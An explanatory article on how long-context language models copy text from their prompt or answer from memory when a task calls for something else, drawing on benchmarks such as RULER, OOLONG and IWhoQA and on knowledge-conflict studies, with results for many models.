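# How long-context language models copy their input or answer from memory instead of doing the task

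## The two failures and how they are measured

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer a question by continuing a text that contains the question and the user's documents. Two errors become more common as that text grows longer. In copying from context, the model repeats part of the text when the task requires something else. In parametric fallback, it answers from what it learned in training when the task requires using the text. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) reported both errors in *RULER*, a set of tests for long inputs. In a word-counting exercise, one model repeated a solved example and another replied "the", "an" and "a".

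For example, a prompt might open with a worked example: a short list of nouns, the question "Which words are most common here?" and the answer "lamp, river, coin". Then comes the real task, a list of 20,000 other nouns followed by the same question. In this list, "walnut", "ladder" and "copper" each occur 300 times and no other noun occurs more than 20 times, so the right answer is "walnut, ladder, copper". A model that copies from the worked example would answer "lamp, river, coin", while one that falls back on memory would answer "the, of, and", which are among the most common words in English but aren't in the list.

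### Tokens, weights and the context window

Models handle text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Google's developer guide *Understand and count tokens* gives "cat" as an example of a single token and says 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. At that rate, the list of 20,000 nouns takes up about 25,000 to 33,000 tokens.

A model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on all the text so far. The software around it picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example "The capital of Hungary is", for which the likely continuation is "Budapest". That name isn't in the prompt. It comes from the model's weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that training adjusts until the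 model predicts its training text well. The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. Weights are also called parameters, so whatever a model can state from them without being told it in the prompt is called "parametric knowledge".

The context is all the text the model can use when it writes the next token. It includes the instructions, the documents, the question and everything the model has written so far. A phrase the model copies therefore becomes part of the context for the next token.

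The context window is the largest context that a model accepts. In 2024 it jumped from about 128,000 tokens to a million with Google's Gemini 1.5 (Breunig, 2026, *The State of Context Engineering*). By late 2026 a million is normal for the leading commercial models. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a million for all four of the latest Claude models, including the cheapest. Google gives Gemini 4 a window of 1,048,576 tokens, which must hold the input, the model's reasoning and its answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* specification gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input can fill up to 922,000. For scale, *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) estimates *War and Peace* at about 753,000 tokens. The size of the window doesn't show how well a model uses the text in it. All the models that Hsieh and colleagues tested had claimed windows of at least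 32,000 tokens, but only half of them still performed satisfactorily at that length.

Attention lets a word near the end of a text depend on a word near the beginning. The model represents each token as a long row of numbers. To update the current token's row, an attention head compares it with the rows of earlier tokens, gives each a share based on how well it matches, and mixes in their information according to those shares. The shares add up to a fixed total, so in a longer text a relevant token competes with more irrelevant ones. A large model has many heads in each of its many layers, and they pick up different relations. Some heads find an earlier occurrence of the same phrase and carry forward the word that followed it, which gives the model a ready way to copy. Between rounds of attention, feed-forward layers transform each token's row separately, and researchers often link stored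 facts to these layers. Designs vary, but Belcak and colleagues note that attention-based mechanisms remain the backbone of all popular language models.

The word list is harder than it looks, probably because no single place in it contains the answer "walnut, ladder, copper". The model must combine hundreds of scattered occurrences to produce it, whereas finding a name in a document only requires attending to one place. Tasks like the word list are called aggregation tasks. The model can give either wrong answer without aggregating anything, by copying the worked example's solution from the prompt or recalling the most common English words from its weights.

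### When copying or recall is right

Every answer draws on the weights, if only for grammar and word meanings. Most good answers also take some facts from the weights and some from the prompt. In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) measured this mixture in nine models of that year. They supplied between 2 and 50 short statements from a Wikipedia article and asked the model to describe the topic. Given four statements about the Boeing 717, including that it is a twin-engine jet airliner, GPT-4o restated them and added that the aircraft can carry up to 117 passengers, which none of the four mentioned. With 30 or more statements in the prompt, about two thirds of the sentences in the answers followed from the prompt. The question was open-ended ("tell me about Boeing 717"), so adding facts was not an error, and a stricter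 question would presumably have drawn fewer additions.

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) sorts tasks by whether a model should copy its input, work out an answer from it or rely on memory. Some tasks need only extraction, such as finding the sentence in a passage that answers a question, and there verbatim copying is correct. Others require the model to work out an answer from the passage alone, to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, or to report both views where they differ. In the word-list example, the same outputs would be correct if the questions were different. "Lamp, river, coin" would correctly answer "What was the solution to the first exercise?", and "the, of, and" would correctly answer "Which words are most common in English?"

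When the prompt and the model's memory disagree, neither should always be trusted. In an example from Fouilhé and colleagues, a model trained before the 2026 football World Cup final has learned that Argentina are the champions, and it should accept a prompt that reports Spain's victory. But someone can also plant false statements in a prompt to mislead the model, and it should resist those.

Current models make both mistakes, relying on a passage when they should answer from memory and on memory when they should use the passage. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 passages that either agreed or disagreed with its own knowledge. When told to use only that knowledge, the model was 89.2% accurate with passages that agreed and 33.7% accurate with passages that plausibly contradicted it. When told to use only the passage, its accuracy fell by about 31 points if the passage made an absurd claim, such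 as that a dance party had carved the grooves on a moon of Mars.

### Detecting the failures

The direct way to detect copying is to compare the output with the prompt. The overlap rate is the share of short word sequences in the output that also occur in the prompt. Sequences are more useful than single words because every word of both the right answer "walnut, ladder, copper" and the copied answer "lamp, river, coin" occurs in the prompt, but only the copied answer occurs there as a phrase. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, make this comparison for models that write out their reasoning and conclude that copying is not harmful in itself. In their tests, correct answers went with more copying from the relevant parts of the prompt and less from the rest. A high overlap rate is therefore a reason to check where the repeated text comes from, except on tasks that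 ask for quotation, where it doesn't indicate a problem.

Fallback leaves no such trace in the prompt, so researchers look for it by removing the documents. A model's score on the same questions without the documents is called the closed-book baseline. If the score with documents falls toward that baseline as the prompt grows, the documents are contributing less and less. Individual answers can be more informative than scores. A model asked for the most common words in a list, but given no list, will probably answer "the, of, and". If it gives the same answer when it has the list, the list has made no difference. When the document and the model's weights hold the same fact, this comparison can't show which one a correct answer came from.

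Researchers can remove that ambiguity by planting an answer that contradicts what the model has memorized. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre et al. (2021) took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer throughout. One altered passage about the First World War said that the United States had declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. A model that still names Germany as the enemy cannot have taken the name from the passage. Longpre et al. sort the replies into original answers, substitutes and everything else, and their memorization ratio is the number of original answers divided by the total of originals and substitutes. A model that gives 20 originals, 50 substitutes and 30 other replies has a ratio of 20 out of 70, or 29%. The ratio excludes the 30 other replies, so two models with equal ratios may differ a good deal in how often the altered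 passage led them to give neither answer.

Contradicting a fact in the prompt only tests whether a model answers from memory if the model knows the fact. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital, and ran similar tests on other kinds of fact. The smaller models almost never answered from memory when the fact was the author of a book, but several of them could not name a single author correctly even without a contradiction in the prompt, so their results are not evidence of careful reading. To avoid this problem, Longpre and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly before the substitution. Sun and colleagues are stricter and count an answer as a model's belief only if the model gives it consistently under several wordings and rejects the alternative.

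A false sentence planted in the prompt can test for either failure, because the instruction determines whether the model should answer from the prompt or from memory. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put one false sentence before a question and varied the instruction. When instructed to rely only on the document, five models correctly followed the false sentence nearly every time. When instructed to use their own knowledge, they still followed it in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. With neither instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Recent models therefore seldom answer from memory in a prompt of a sentence or two unless instructed to, so a high rate of answers from memory in a long prompt needs further explanation.

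These percentages do not transfer easily from one test to another. Fouilhé and colleagues found that rewording the question alone could shift a model's reliance on memory by tens of percentage points. The percentages also do not measure how often the problem occurs in practice. According to Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, real retrieved documents rarely contradict what a model knows outright, and artificial tests overstate the importance of such contradictions. Planted contradictions are most useful for identifying which source a model used on a given question.

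### Why testers invent their material

A model trained on many copies of *War and Peace* can answer questions about the plot without using the copy in its prompt, so its score will mix reading with recall. Testers can avoid this by using documents that appeared after the model's training ended or by making the material up. In a typical "needle in a haystack" test, the tester hides a sentence in a long run of unrelated text and then asks about it. Hsieh and colleagues hide sentences such as "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345". The number is arbitrary, so the model can't have learned it in training. A model can still answer from memory when the material is invented, but it earns no points for doing so. The list of nouns works in the same way, since a model can't have learned in training that "walnut" occurs 300 times in it.

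But such tests leave out the many tasks that need memory as well as reading. In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025) tested both by asking for "the favorite thing of the person who wrote" a certain book. The model has to recall the author's name from its weights and find the favorite thing in a sentence hidden in the text. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, scored 98.8% on the ordinary hidden-sentence test and 67.5% on this one in their hardest setting. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on invented material and still be weak at combining the two sources.

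### Other errors that look similar

A model can also read the right text and miss something in it. In one test, Hsieh and colleagues filled the whole prompt with near-identical "magic number" sentences, and the model Yi-34B often returned a number from a sentence near the right one. It had used roughly the right part of the prompt, but not precisely enough. Or a model can invent something that neither the prompt nor its training supports. The table adds one error of each kind to the word-list example ("brindlet" is not a word) and lists what the checks would show.

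| Answer | Repeats a phrase from the prompt | Same answer with no lists in the prompt | All words occur in the real list | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walnut, ladder, copper | no | no | yes | correct |
| lamp, river, coin | yes | no | no | copying from context |
| the, of, and | no | yes | no | parametric fallback |
| walnut, ladder, garden | no | no | yes | evidence missed or miscounted |
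| walnut, ladder, brindlet | no | no | no | invention |

In real cases, the hardest distinction to draw is between recall and invention. Tao and colleagues first labeled every sentence that did not follow from the prompt as parametric, then checked those sentences against an outside source to separate true statements from false ones. A false statement may still be recalled, since a model can learn a mistake in training and repeat it. The closed-book comparison helps because a learned mistake should tend to recur when the documents are removed, while an invention is more likely to change. One error can also lead to another. A model that fails to find the relevant passage may answer from its weights instead, so the output shows parametric fallback even though the problem began with a failed search.

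## Word-counting tests answered with copied text or with "the", "an" and "a"

The wrong answers in the word-list example are modeled on real ones that Hsieh and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA found in 2024 while testing 17 models on long prompts. They wanted to test more than whether a model can find one hidden sentence, which most models could already do almost perfectly. On the easiest version of that test, 16 of the 17 scored at least 99% with a prompt of about 32,000 tokens.

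RULER has 13 tasks. In eight, the model has to find hidden sentences; in two, answer questions about documents; in two, list the most frequent words in a text; and in one, follow a chain of variables. A program generates the prompts, so they can be any length. Hsieh and colleagues used 500 prompts per task at each of six lengths, doubling from 4K to 128K tokens, for a total of 39,000 prompts per model. They chose tasks that most models did reasonably well at 4K, so that a low score at 128K would reflect the longer prompt rather than a basic inability to do the task.

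The pass mark was 85.6%, which an older model, Llama 2 7B, scored at 4K tokens, the most text it accepts. GPT-4 had a claimed window of 128K but passed only up to 64K. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro passed at 128K, with 94.4%.

Hsieh and colleagues made the models answer at once by writing the first words of each reply themselves. In one of the counting tasks, the reply began, "The top 10 words that appear most often in the list are:", and the model continued from there. This prevented refusals and explanations, but it also meant that a model could not reply that the list was too long to count or keep a written tally. *Recursive Sparse Attention* (2026), which rebuilds the tests, gives the official reply limits as 120 and 50 tokens for the two counting tasks and 30 for the variable chain. Hsieh and colleagues also used greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable next token,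 so random sampling did not cause the strange answers.

The score is the share of the correct items that appear in the reply. A model that names six of the ten correct words gets 60%, and extra wrong words don't lower the score. A reply that copies the worked example, or lists common English words from memory, scores roughly zero.

### The counting tasks and the variable chain

In common words extraction, the model gets a numbered list of ordinary English words and the question "What are the 10 most common words in the above list?" Ten words occur 30 times each and every other word occurs 3 times. The program lengthens the prompt by adding more rare words, so the ten common words take up 300 entries however long the list is. They fill 30% of a 1,000-entry list but only 1.5% of a 20,000-entry list, where each of them appears about once in 670 entries. Before the real list, the prompt contains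 a worked example with a list, the question and the right answer.

Frequent words extraction uses invented words and has no worked example. *Learning how to Forget* (2026), which trains models on RULER's tasks, gives "nwlwst", "rspvov" and "hmcxdl" as a sample answer. The model has to name the three most frequent words in the text. Their frequencies follow a curve modeled on Zipf's law, a pattern in real languages in which a few words are very common and most are rare. If the text has N words, the word at rank k occurs about

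k^(−α) × N / ζ(α)

times. The exponent α sets how steeply the counts fall from one rank to the next. The divisor ζ(α) is the sum 1 + 1/2^α + 1/3^α and so on, and it makes the counts for all the ranks add up to N. Hsieh and colleagues set α to 2 for their main scores, which makes ζ(α) about 1.645. The program replaces the top-ranked word with dots, and the prompt tells the model to ignore them, so the right answer consists of ranks 2, 3 and 4. For a text of 10,000 words the formula gives these counts:

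| Rank | Role in the task | Count at α = 2 | Count at α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dots, to be ignored | 6,079 | 3,828 |
| 2 | answer | 1,520 | 1,353 |
| 3 | answer | 675 | 737 |
| 4 | answer | 380 | 478 |
| 5 | most frequent wrong word | 243 | 342 |

The hardest comparison is between rank 4, which belongs in the answer, and rank 5, which doesn't. The ratio of their counts is (5/4)^α, since N and ζ(α) cancel, or about 1.56 at α = 2 and 1.40 at α = 1.5. The difference between the counts is nearly the same in both columns, 137 and 136, but a model that tracks frequency only roughly will confuse 478 with 342 more easily than 380 with 243. Yi-34B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, did get worse at the task as Hsieh and colleagues lowered α.

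A longer text doesn't narrow this margin, because N cancels. In the common-words task, by contrast, every added entry makes the ten common words a smaller part of the list.

Variable tracking is relevant here because its prompt also opens with a worked example, although the task involves no counting. The program scatters statements such as "VAR X1 = 12345" and "VAR X2 = X1" through filler text about green grass and blue sky, and the model must list every variable equal to 12345. The standard setting has five such variables, each after the first defined by the one before it, so the model has to follow four links.

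### Copied answers

With prompts of 128K tokens, more than 80% of Yi-34B's output in the common-words task was copied from the worked example. With short prompts, it did not copy at all. The table shows percentage scores for Yi-34B and some other models on the two counting tasks (averaged together) and on the eight hidden-sentence tasks.

| Model | Claimed window | Counting, 4K | Counting, 32K | Counting, 128K | Hidden sentences, 32K | Hidden sentences, 128K |
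|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1M | 97.7 | 98.6 | 90.9 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| GPT-4 | 128K | 99.0 | 95.0 | 79.7 | 98.3 | 84.8 |
| Yi-34B | 200K | 91.4 | 75.3 | 43.4 | 95.1 | 90.2 |
| LWM 7B | 1M | 61.3 | 32.8 | 29.1 | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 32K | 94.3 | 48.5 | 33.7 | 85.5 | 10.7 |
| LongAlpaca 13B | 32K | 33.0 | 23.2 | 0.0 | 53.2 | 0.0 |

The prompts were well within Yi-34B's claimed window of 200K tokens, and at 128K the model still scored 90.2% on finding hidden sentences. A general failure to use prompts of that length therefore doesn't explain the copying.

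Yi-34B also copied more in some tasks than in others. Its scores on the two counting tasks average 43.4%, so they add up to 86.8. If copying left it with less than 20% on common words, it must have scored more than about 67% on frequent words, where the prompt has no worked example. Hsieh and colleagues report less copying there. They also saw copying in variable tracking, which has a worked example, but Yi-34B scored 76.8% on that task at 128K, so it can have copied in at most about a quarter of its replies. Its other mistakes in that task included empty replies and variables from the wrong chain, and models that didn't copy also often made these mistakes.

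The prompt's wording may be one cause. The worked example presumably ends with the same phrase as the real task, "The top 10 words that appear most often in the list are:", followed by ten words. Attention heads that continue a repeated phrase would then copy the example's answer.

When Hsieh and colleagues removed the worked example, Yi-34B copied the beginning of the input instead. They suggest that attention sinks are the likely reason. A head's attention always adds up to the same total, so some tokens must receive it even when none is a good match. Models learn to put the surplus on the first few tokens, which are visible from every later position. These tokens, the sinks, collect a large share of attention whatever they contain.

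The worked example sits at the beginning of the prompt, so copying the example and copying the beginning could be the same behavior. Sinks might then explain both results. They might also explain why length matters, if attention to the relevant words gets thinner as the list grows while the share going to the sinks stays the same. But the suggestion appears only in a footnote, and Hsieh and colleagues didn't test it. Sinks also attract attention even when their content is irrelevant, so attention to the first tokens doesn't by itself explain why a model would write them out. Moving the worked example to the middle of the prompt would help separate the effect of its position from that of its wording.

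The prompt format may also have contributed. Chat models normally receive prompts with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. Hsieh and colleagues gave Yi-34B plain text without these markers, the same format they used for base models, which have learned to continue documents but not to follow instructions. Repeating an earlier passage is a fairly natural way to continue a document. But the format can't be the whole explanation, because LWM and LongAlpaca also copied, and both received their prompts in a chat format. LWM's input, like Yi-34B's, was much shorter than its claimed context window. Other models copied less, including Mixtral, a larger relative of the Mistral model in the table.

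### "The", "an" and "a"

Some models that didn't copy the example answered from memory instead. Mistral-7B-v0.2, a small model, sometimes answered the common-words question with very frequent English words such as "the", "an" and "a". Hsieh and colleagues describe this as using parametric knowledge, which is what a model learned in training, in place of the list. They saw it especially in long prompts. Yi-34B similarly shifted toward answering from memory when asked questions about documents.

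The words in the reply are good evidence for that reading. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025), a later set of counting tests, describes RULER's list as random nouns, and "the", "an" and "a" are not nouns. The model also can't have counted the words in the instructions around the list by mistake. Those contain "the" several times and "a" once, but never "an", while "words", "list" and "often" each occur at least three times. The reply roughly fits a question about the most common words in English, but "an" is much rarer than "of" or "and", so the model seems to have produced typical common words rather than a frequency table it had memorized.

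Newer models do something similar when they have no text to count. Bertsch and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about episodes of a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons, but left out the transcripts. Typical questions asked how many dice rolls an episode contained or which type of roll was most frequent. Each model answered 100 questions three times, and the best run got six right. Some of the correct answers were lucky numerical guesses. The others named "attack" or "perception" as the most frequent roll, which are two of the most common rolls in the game generally. The instructions told the models to rely on memory, so guessing was not a mistake, but these answers show that a model with only its weights to go on can guess whatever is common in general. The answers "the", "an" and "a" fit this pattern.

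Mistral might also have written common words because it had lost track of the prompt altogether, not because it was answering a question about English. Its claimed window is 32K, and Hsieh and colleagues tested it at up to four times that length. Its average over all 13 tasks was 75.4% at 32K, 49.0% at 64K and 13.8% at 128K. At 128K it found only about a tenth of the hidden sentences and scored zero on variable tracking. The words come from the weights under either explanation, but if the model had stopped working, we couldn't learn much from its replies about models that are still inside their windows.

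The scores at 32K, a length the model was supposed to handle, suggest that overrunning the window is only part of the cause. Counting failed first, with its average falling from 94.3% to 48.5% while the model still scored 85.5% on hidden sentences and 85.0% on variable tracking. The 48.5% average could mean near-total failure on one counting task and near-perfect results on the other. The scores don't show whether "the", "an" and "a" appeared at 32K or only in longer prompts, and Hsieh and colleagues say "sometimes" without giving a rate. A count of these replies at each length would help, as would the model's answer to the same question with the list removed.

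The answer format probably encouraged both errors. A model that can't keep track of the counts must still write ten words immediately after "are:". It can copy the ten words from the worked example, which are already in the right format, or recall words that are plausibly "common". With another format, such a model might respond differently.

### Counting tests without a forced answer

NVIDIA's *Long-context*, a guide to the company's testing software, says that the forced opening may not apply to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, or to chat models in general. NVIDIA now offers a version of RULER without it. ONERULER, a 2025 benchmark based on RULER, covers English and 25 other languages, and its instructions are written for models trained to follow them. Its hardest task was listing the ten most common words, which reasoning models tended to overthink.

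Bertsch and colleagues measured the same tendency in a more realistic setting. OOLONG-synth, one half of their benchmark, fills the prompt with short items such as text messages, headlines and app reviews, each with a date and a user number. The model must sort the items into categories and answer a question about the whole collection, such as which category is most common or how the mix of categories changed after a certain date. OOLONG-real, the other half, uses the Dungeons & Dragons transcripts, with answers that fans of the show compiled by hand.

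The individual steps are easy, since Bertsch and colleagues had removed the few items that two weaker models both misclassified. Yet most models scored below 50% at 128K tokens. When Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct category next to each item and retested four models, scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, so most of the difficulty must lie in finding the relevant items and adding them up.

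Without a forced opening, the models failed in other ways. DeepSeek-R1 scored below random guessing on OOLONG-synth, although it did reasonably well on the transcripts. Bertsch and colleagues used another model to classify 2,400 of its reasoning traces and found that 56.3% contained no answer. DeepSeek-R1 apparently tried to label every item before working out which ones mattered, and ran out of room. 26.6% of the traces contained debate about whether the task was possible given the length of the input. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no answer to 64% of the questions at 256K, and Gemini 3 Pro to 45%, because they had used up their allowance on reasoning.

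Other models declined to answer some questions. At 256K, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the OOLONG-synth questions and got 44.5% of those right, or about 37% of all the questions. The later GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% and got 52.8% of those right, or about 17% of all the questions. The newer model therefore scored much lower overall, although it was more accurate when it tried. A refusal at least shows that the model had difficulty, which RULER's original format would have hidden by producing ten words instead.

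### Where current models stand

On RULER itself, the best models now score about as well with long prompts as with short ones. In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (2026) gave GPT-5.4 prompts of 10K to 320K tokens. The model averaged 95.4% at both ends of the range and never fell below 92.9%. Sandlund calls the benchmark "largely saturated" for leading models. SK Telecom, a smaller developer in South Korea, reports slightly lower scores for its model A.X K2, with 92.7% at 128K and 86.6% at 256K.

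An average over 13 tasks can hide a failure in one of them, since eight are hidden-sentence tasks. Sandlund used five questions per task, so GPT-5.4's average at 320K means it lost a total of 0.6 of one task's score. If the whole loss came from the common-words task, the model would still have scored 40% on it. It may well have scored 100% on that task, because three wrong answers among the ten document questions would give the same average.

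For his own system, Sandlund trained a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to split a long document among copies of itself, each handling at most 8,000 tokens. The copies pass their results back up to be combined. At 320K tokens, this system averaged 85.8% on RULER despite scoring only 18% on common words, down from 100% at 10K. It had perfect scores on hidden sentences and scored 93% on frequent words.

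The frequency settings probably explain the difference between the two counting tasks. Sandlund says that the system loses information when it combines its counts, and that this does more harm as rare words dilute the common ones. A 320K-token document makes at least 40 pieces of 8,000 tokens. A common word with 30 occurrences appears less than once per piece on average, so it looks much like a rare word there. If each copy reports only the words that stand out in its own piece, it will seldom report the right ones. In the frequent-words task, the leading words make up the same share of every piece, about 15% for the word at rank 2, so they stand out in each one.

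Harder tests still show a clear decline as inputs get longer. In the newest OOLONG-synth scores for a leading model, also from Sandlund, GPT-5.4 fell from 71.8% at 10K tokens to 47.9% at 320K. Random guessing would score 22.6% and 16.1% at those lengths. He used only 30 questions per length, so the individual figures are rough, but scores fell at almost every step. On the larger question set of Bertsch and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 90.9% at 8K to 62.4% at 128K, and GPT-5 from 85.6% to 46.4%. Length also matters more in NVIDIA's second version of RULER than in the first. GPT-4.1 scored 91.2% on it at 8K and 75.2% at a million tokens, while the open model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct fell from 87.3% to 36.1%.

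Models have improved much faster at finding text. In OpenAI's eight-needle test, a model has to pick out one particular passage from several similar ones. The programmer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on this test with prompts of 256K to 512K tokens, and 96.3% with prompts of 512K to a million. A high score doesn't show that a model can also count over such lengths. GPT-5.2 did very well on the same kind of test but fell well behind its predecessor on OOLONG-synth.

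Aggregation scores for the newest models are scarce. The closest available results are for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on GraphWalks, a test that fills the prompt with the links of a large network and asks which points have a certain connection to a given one. According to Agentpedia, a website that summarizes model releases, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 at a million tokens on questions about direct links to a point. On questions that required working outward through the network step by step, it scored 91.1 at 256K tokens and 79.4 at a million, while Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1.

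## Questions answered from memory when the documents are in the prompt

In RULER's two question-answering tasks, Yi-34B made less use of the documents as the prompt grew. The questions come from SQuAD, where each needs a single passage, and HotpotQA, where each needs facts from more than one. Both are older collections based on Wikipedia. Hsieh and colleagues placed the passages with the answer among others drawn at random from the same collection, and added more of these distractors to lengthen the prompt.

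As the number of distractors grew, Yi-34B's score approached its closed-book baseline. Some of its replies were unrelated to the question, and others matched the answers it gave with no documents. Hsieh and colleagues attributed most of the decline to the model making up answers and making weaker use of the documents.

A score near the baseline doesn't prove that a model is answering from memory. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right with no documents and 42 right with a very long prompt. It may have ignored the documents throughout, or it may have found the right passage for 20 questions and then got only 22 of the other 80 right because the irrelevant text interfered with its recall. The repeated wrong answers are better evidence, but Hsieh and colleagues don't say how common they were.

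Yi-34B was much better at finding hidden sentences in prompts of the same length. A question about a "magic number" repeats the wording of the sentence that answers it, but a question about a Wikipedia passage usually words the fact differently, so the model has to match meanings. A model has probably also seen many of the Wikipedia facts in training, so it can answer from memory instead.

### Two people with the same name

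Fu and colleagues designed a test that shows whether an answer came from the documents or from the model's memory. They started from WhoQA, a set of questions about people and things that share a name. They first asked each question in five wordings without any documents, and kept only names for which the model gave the same answer every time. For example, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 answered all five wordings of "What is Wang Nan's occupation?" by saying that Wang Nan is a table tennis player. Because models remember different things, Fu and colleagues built a separate set of 300 examples for each model. They called the result IWhoQA.

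Each example comes in two versions. In IWhoQA-Parametric, the prompt contains a passage that agrees with the model's memory, here a biography of the table tennis player. In IWhoQA-Conflict, the passage is about another Wang Nan, a speed skater who competed at the 2010 Winter Olympics, and the expected answer is "speed skater".

Neither passage contains anything false, so the model has no reason to distrust the text, which is an advantage over tests that plant an error. But the conflict is also milder than the name suggests. A model that answers "table tennis player" has failed to use the passage, but its answer is true of one Wang Nan.

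Fu and colleagues tested two small models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They changed the prompts only by adding irrelevant text, which lengthened them to up to about 30,000 tokens for Mistral and 120,000 for Llama. They limited replies to 32 tokens and counted only those that clearly matched one of the two answers, so their results don't show how often a longer prompt led to an invented answer or no answer.

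Both models did worse when the passage conflicted with their memory, and the difference grew with prompt length, reaching 10 percentage points for Llama. The share of answers from memory also rose with length, most clearly for Llama, but it reached at most about 15% in the charts, and most replies followed the passage at every length. The shift toward memory was modest, at least for these two models and a single clear passage.

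Comparing the two versions gives a rough measure of how often a model fails to use the passage. A model that doesn't use the table tennis player's biography can still answer correctly from memory, but it will probably give the wrong answer if it doesn't use the speed skater's. A 10-point difference therefore suggests that Llama answered without the passage in about one case in ten. It doesn't show whether Llama failed to find the passage or found it and answered from memory anyway.

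### Better search can weaken recall

Fu and colleagues then asked whether STRING, a method that helps models find information in long prompts, would also help them use their memory. Most models represent the distance between two tokens with a technique called RoPE (rotary position embedding). Very long distances are less common in training, and models tend to handle them badly. STRING modifies RoPE by replacing large distances with smaller ones that are more common in training, without retraining the model.

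Fu and colleagues sorted HotpotQA questions by whether the documents or the model's memory had the right answer. STRING raised both models' scores when the documents were right and memory was wrong, but lowered them when memory was right and the documents were related but unhelpful. Each set had 200 questions, except Llama's set where memory was right, which had 93.

The same thing happened when Fu and colleagues replaced the biographies in IWhoQA with unrelated text, so that the models had to answer from memory. Although the models had already given a consistent answer to each question with no documents, their accuracy was roughly 50 to 70% for Mistral and 20 to 60% for Llama, judging by the scales of the charts. Strict scoring may explain part of the loss, since a correct answer worded differently might not count. According to the researchers, the models ignored the unrelated text more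 as it grew longer and relied on memory again, but with STRING they attended more to the text and drew wrong answers from it.

The same model can therefore rely too much on the prompt when the answer isn't there and too little when it is. STRING would look like a pure improvement on a benchmark that only tests whether models can find sentences hidden in the prompt.

This is why Fu and colleagues proposed the test about the "favorite thing" of a book's author. Answering it takes both abilities. If the book is *The Stranger*, the model has to find the sentence about Albert Camus in a long series of essays. The prompt may also contain up to three sentences about other people, such as "The favorite thing of John Gould is writing poetry". Fu and colleagues used only books whose authors both Mistral and Llama had named consistently. They used prompts of 40 different lengths and placed the target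 sentence at 10 different depths. The score is the share of the expected answer's tokens that appear in the reply. The table gives averages with a limit of 64 tokens per reply.

| Model | No other people | One other person | Three other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 97.8 | 63.3 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 90.3 | 74.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95.8 | 89.9 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.7 | 88.5 | 77.0 |
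| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.0 | 94.3 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.2 | 99.5 | 98.9 |

When the text mentions no other people, a model can skip the recall step and look for the only sentence about a favorite thing. Adding one sentence removed that shortcut and lowered Mistral's score by a third. Extra sentences made almost no difference on the ordinary hidden-sentence test.

Llama's 70B version did no better than its 8B version, but Qwen2.5 improved from 77.0% to 98.9% with a larger model, although Fu and colleagues hadn't checked which authors the Qwen models knew. When replies were limited to 32 tokens and the text mentioned no other people, Qwen2.5-72B scored only 64.0%, because its replies began with a statement that it couldn't see the information and were cut off before giving it.

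Very long prompts made the test harder. With three other people included in the test, a version of Qwen2.5-7B built for a million tokens scored 79.4% when Fu and colleagues capped the input at 128K tokens and 43.2% when they used its full window. Either step could have failed, because the test doesn't record whether the model recalled the right author.

### In short prompts, the context usually wins

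Models appear much less likely to answer from memory in tests with short prompts. When Jeripity Venkata put one false sentence before a question, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered according to that sentence 97.6% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did so even more often. The 450 questions were mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film, and ranged from obscure subjects to famous ones.

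GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence even on questions it could answer correctly. Without that sentence, it got 62% of the questions right and Claude got 52%. In a variant that reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer ("You said..."), it followed the false sentence on 98.2% of the questions it had answered correctly and 98.3% of the rest. Llama 4 Maverick followed the sentence less often on questions it could answer correctly (57%) than on the others (83%).

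The models followed the false sentence less often when they had already answered the question in an earlier turn of the conversation. GPT-5.5 then followed it 84.0% of the time and Claude 85.1%. The subject's fame now mattered too, with GPT-5.5 following the false sentence on 94.6% of the questions about the most obscure subjects and 71.0% of those about the most famous. This setup doesn't only test memory against the prompt, because a model's earlier answer is also part of the context. GPT-5.5's stored knowledge may have influenced whether it followed its earlier answer or the new sentence.

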